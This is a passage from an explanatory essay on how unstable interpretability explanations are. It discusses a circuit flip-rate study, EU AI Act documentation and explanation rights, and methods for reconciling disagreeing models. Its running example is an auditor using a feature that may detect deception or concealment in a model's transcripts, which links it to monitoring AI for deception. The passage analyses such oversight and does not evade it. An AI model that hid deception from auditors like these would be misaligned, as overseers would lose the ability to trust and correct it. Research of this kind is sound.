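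Mahale also compared the circuits with random ones of the same sizes. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for the discovered circuits and 42.3% for the random ones. The discovered circuits therefore carry some information about the model, though not enough for two analysts to agree reliably. Among circuits of all sizes, the random ones looked more stable, with a flip rate of 67.7%, because every random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches all the model's components and so leads to the same statement.

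Circuits that look different may still compute the same thing, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found when it varied the inputs. The median pair of circuits in Mahale's study shared only 4% of their combined connections. If these circuits computed the same thing, they should succeed and fail on the same examples. They agreed on 60% of examples, barely more than expected by chance given how often each circuit was right.

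The 73.2% probably overstates how often two careful analysts would disagree. About a third of the 7,561 circuits had only 10 connections, and the smallest circuits were about 51% accurate, compared with 95% for the largest. An analyst who checked accuracy would have rejected many of the small ones. They were kept largely because one of the four metrics, which supplied 52% of the results, accepted almost any circuit. The study also counts every combination of settings equally, although analysts tend to choose a few popular ones. But the flip rate was still 57% among circuits with 2,000 connections, so excluding the smallest circuits would not remove the problem.

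The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale plans to repeat it on Pythia-160M and notes that the flip rate could be higher or lower in larger models.

The same measures would work for feature labels. Resampling the test texts shows how much the winning label depends on which texts were drawn. To measure a flip rate, we would also vary the explainer model, the judge and the metric. Suppose that in 100 such analyses of the invented feature, A wins 50 times, B 30 and C 20. The flip rate is 63% and $\pi^*$ is 50%, so A is not filable at any of the three tolerances.

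Passing the filability test would be weaker evidence than it sounds. If exactly 80% of analyses agree, 32% to 36% of pairs of analyses still disagree, which is above Mahale's own threshold for instability. Whoever files the statement also declares which settings count as defensible, and can raise $\pi^*$ by declaring few. Vague statements pass easily. All 100 analyses of the invented feature support "active only when something is being concealed", so that statement has a $\pi^*$ of 100%. Analysts who all use the same fiction-heavy texts could also agree on A when B is right.

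### What the EU AI Act asks for

Mahale modelled the statements on the EU's AI Act, which regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Providers of these systems must prepare technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what it has to contain. The list includes:

- the general logic of the system and its algorithms, and the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions
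- an assessment of the technical measures that deployers (the organisations using the system) need in order to interpret its outputs
- testing procedures, metrics and signed test reports, with a description of why the metrics are appropriate
- the system's capabilities and limitations

Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a separate right to an explanation. If a deployer relies on a listed high-risk system for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, an affected person who considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations". These must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to the full text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure.

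An amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the documentation duties without changing the Annex IV list or Article 86. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

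The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX of the Act, whereas the postponement covers only parts of Chapter III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable, so Article 86 formally applies already. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying listed systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear what anyone can demand under it before then.

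None of these provisions mentions circuits or features. A provider might describe a system's general logic through its inputs, training objective and architecture, without explaining any internal activation. Mahale's result is a warning to providers who choose to rely on interpretability, but it doesn't show that providers in general can't comply.

If a provider relies on feature explanations, reporting several for the same feature seems compatible with the EU AI Act's documentation rules. Annex IV requires assumptions, limitations and test reports, but not a single explanation. Reporting one explanation and withholding others that predict equally well may be riskier. Providers that give authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or, for companies, 1% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Whether withholding the other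 explanations would make the information incomplete is untested.

A set of tied explanations is less useful to a person who has been refused a loan. Suppose that a feature raised the applicant's risk score, and that "irregular income" and "self-employment" are tied labels for it. Listing both would hardly give the applicant a clear explanation. The lender could truthfully say that information about the applicant's work and income raised the score, since this is true under both labels. But a self-employed applicant with a steady income could dispute a finding of irregular income, and the broader statement doesn't reveal whether there was one. A better approach, which needs no feature label, would be to rerun the application with the employment status changed, then with the income history changed, and tell the applicant which change affected the score.

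### Deciding under a tie

An auditor may have to act before anyone resolves a tie between labels. This is easy when the same action is best under every tied label. In the invented audit, the auditor must decide whether to read the transcripts on which the feature was inactive. Suppose that missing a deceptive transcript is $m$ times as bad as having to read one, and that a reader always recognises deception. Reading a transcript is then worthwhile if the chance that it is deceptive is greater than $1/m$. That chance is 10% under B and 2.3% under A, so reading is worthwhile under B if $m$ is above 10 and under A if $m$ is above about 44. The choice of label therefore matters only if $m$ is between those values. Below that range the auditor can skip these transcripts, and above it the auditor should read them all.

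Within the range, the auditor needs a rule for choosing. With $m = 20$, the expected costs per transcript are:

| Action | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0.46 | 2 |
| Read | 1 | 1 |

A cautious auditor chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, which is to read. The auditor doesn't have to estimate how likely each label is, but any label in the tied set can then determine the choice. A far-fetched label with alarming implications could force the auditor to read everything, so this rule works only if the researcher has properly tested the more extreme labels in the set.

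An auditor who weights the losses by credence avoids this problem but needs defensible credences. At odds of 4 to 1 for A, the expected loss from skipping is 0.79, so the auditor skips, while at the same odds for B it is 1.71, so the auditor reads. When reasonable priors lead to opposite actions, the worst-case rule is safer and easier to justify to someone with a different prior.

An organisation can also send difficult cases to a person instead of deciding them automatically. Banerjee and colleagues designed such a system for language model predictions. It sends a case to an expert if the combined vote of several equally good models is close, or if small changes to the input change their predictions. The system can err by sending an expert a correct prediction or by letting an incorrect one through. Compared with checking a single model, using several greatly reduced the second kind of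 error and only moderately increased the number of cases sent to experts.

In the invented example, A, B and C lead to the same answer on 830 to 850 of the 1,000 snippets. That answer is right about 92% of the time, compared with 86% for A on all the snippets. So disagreement picks out many of the difficult cases, but about 8% of the unanimous answers are still wrong. Banerjee and colleagues point out that models can also agree and all be wrong. They assume that the expert gives the right answer, which may not be true when deception is well hidden.

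Fairness researchers have also proposed picking one of the equally good models at random. The motive, as Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Allocation Multiplicity*, is that the same people may be rejected everywhere if many employers use similar models, and varying the models could spread the errors. Different audit teams have a similar reason to use different labels for the same feature, since one wrong label would then not mislead all of them, although picking a label at random wouldn't make an audit fairer.

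### Making the predictions agree

Abstaining leaves the disagreement in place. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, try to remove it by editing the models' predictions. Their main method, pairwise reconciliation, works as follows:

1. Find the two models whose predictions differ most on a set of cases with known outcomes.
2. Collect the cases on which one model's prediction is clearly higher than the other's.
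3. Find out which of the two has the larger squared error on those cases.
4. Shift that model's predictions there by a fixed amount, partly towards the true outcomes and partly towards the average of all the models.
5. Keep the shift only if it reduces the error enough, and apply it to new cases on which the two models disagree in the same direction.
6. Repeat until the models nearly agree or no further shift helps.

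If $\bar{f}$ is the weaker model's average prediction on those cases, $\bar{y}$ the average outcome, $\bar{m}$ the average prediction of all the models before any editing, and $\lambda$ the weight given to the outcomes, the shift is

$$z = \lambda(\bar{y} - \bar{f}) + (1 - \lambda)(\bar{m} - \bar{f})$$

Haghighat and colleagues tested the method with 25 models on each of four datasets, including COMPAS. The share of predictions that differed by more than 0.05 between models fell by between 91% and nearly 100%. Accuracy ranged from 0.7% lower to 2.6% higher than with simply averaging the models. This result is useful for a lender or a court that needs consistent predictions.

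For explanations, the agreement can be empty. Suppose that A and B disagree on 20 snippets, and that on all of them the judge gives a 90% chance of activity under A and 10% under B. The feature is active on 11 of the 20, or 55%. B has the larger error, so the method corrects it first. The average of the two predictions is 50%, and with $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$ the shift is

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.55 - 0.10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.50 - 0.10) = 0.425$$

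This moves B's prediction to 52.5%. A now has the larger error, and the same formula shifts its prediction down by 0.375, also to 52.5%. The two agree after two steps, but nobody has learned whether the feature responds to deception in general or only to deception in fiction.

The next step makes this worse by applying the same shifts to new texts on which A and B disagree in the same way, including every fraudulent invoice. Both edited predictions give the feature a 52.5% chance of being active on such an invoice. An invoice would have been a good test of the original labels, but a researcher would learn hardly anything about the edited predictions from it. The edited predictions also no longer follow from the wording of either label. Haghighat and colleagues suggest training a single interpretable model to imitate the reconciled predictions. The equivalent for labels would be a new description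 that fits those predictions, but it might not describe the feature.

Reconciliation also can't correct an error that all the models share, because they don't disagree about it. Haghighat and colleagues acknowledge this and add a second method, local patching, which moves each model's predictions towards the outcomes of similar cases whether or not the models disagree. They measured how far predictions were from the outcomes of the 30 most similar cases. Pairwise reconciliation reduced that distance by only 1% to 5%, and local patching by 6% to 14%. But local patching needs similar cases with known outcomes, and the 1,000 snippets contain hardly any lies outside fiction.

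Their third method, outlier correction, would do harm here. It overwrites recorded outcomes that the models, on average, confidently get wrong, assuming that the record is probably faulty. But a recorded activation is a direct measurement, so if all the tied labels fail to predict it, the labels are more likely to be wrong than the measurement. Overwriting those activations would erase the evidence for an explanation that nobody has proposed yet.
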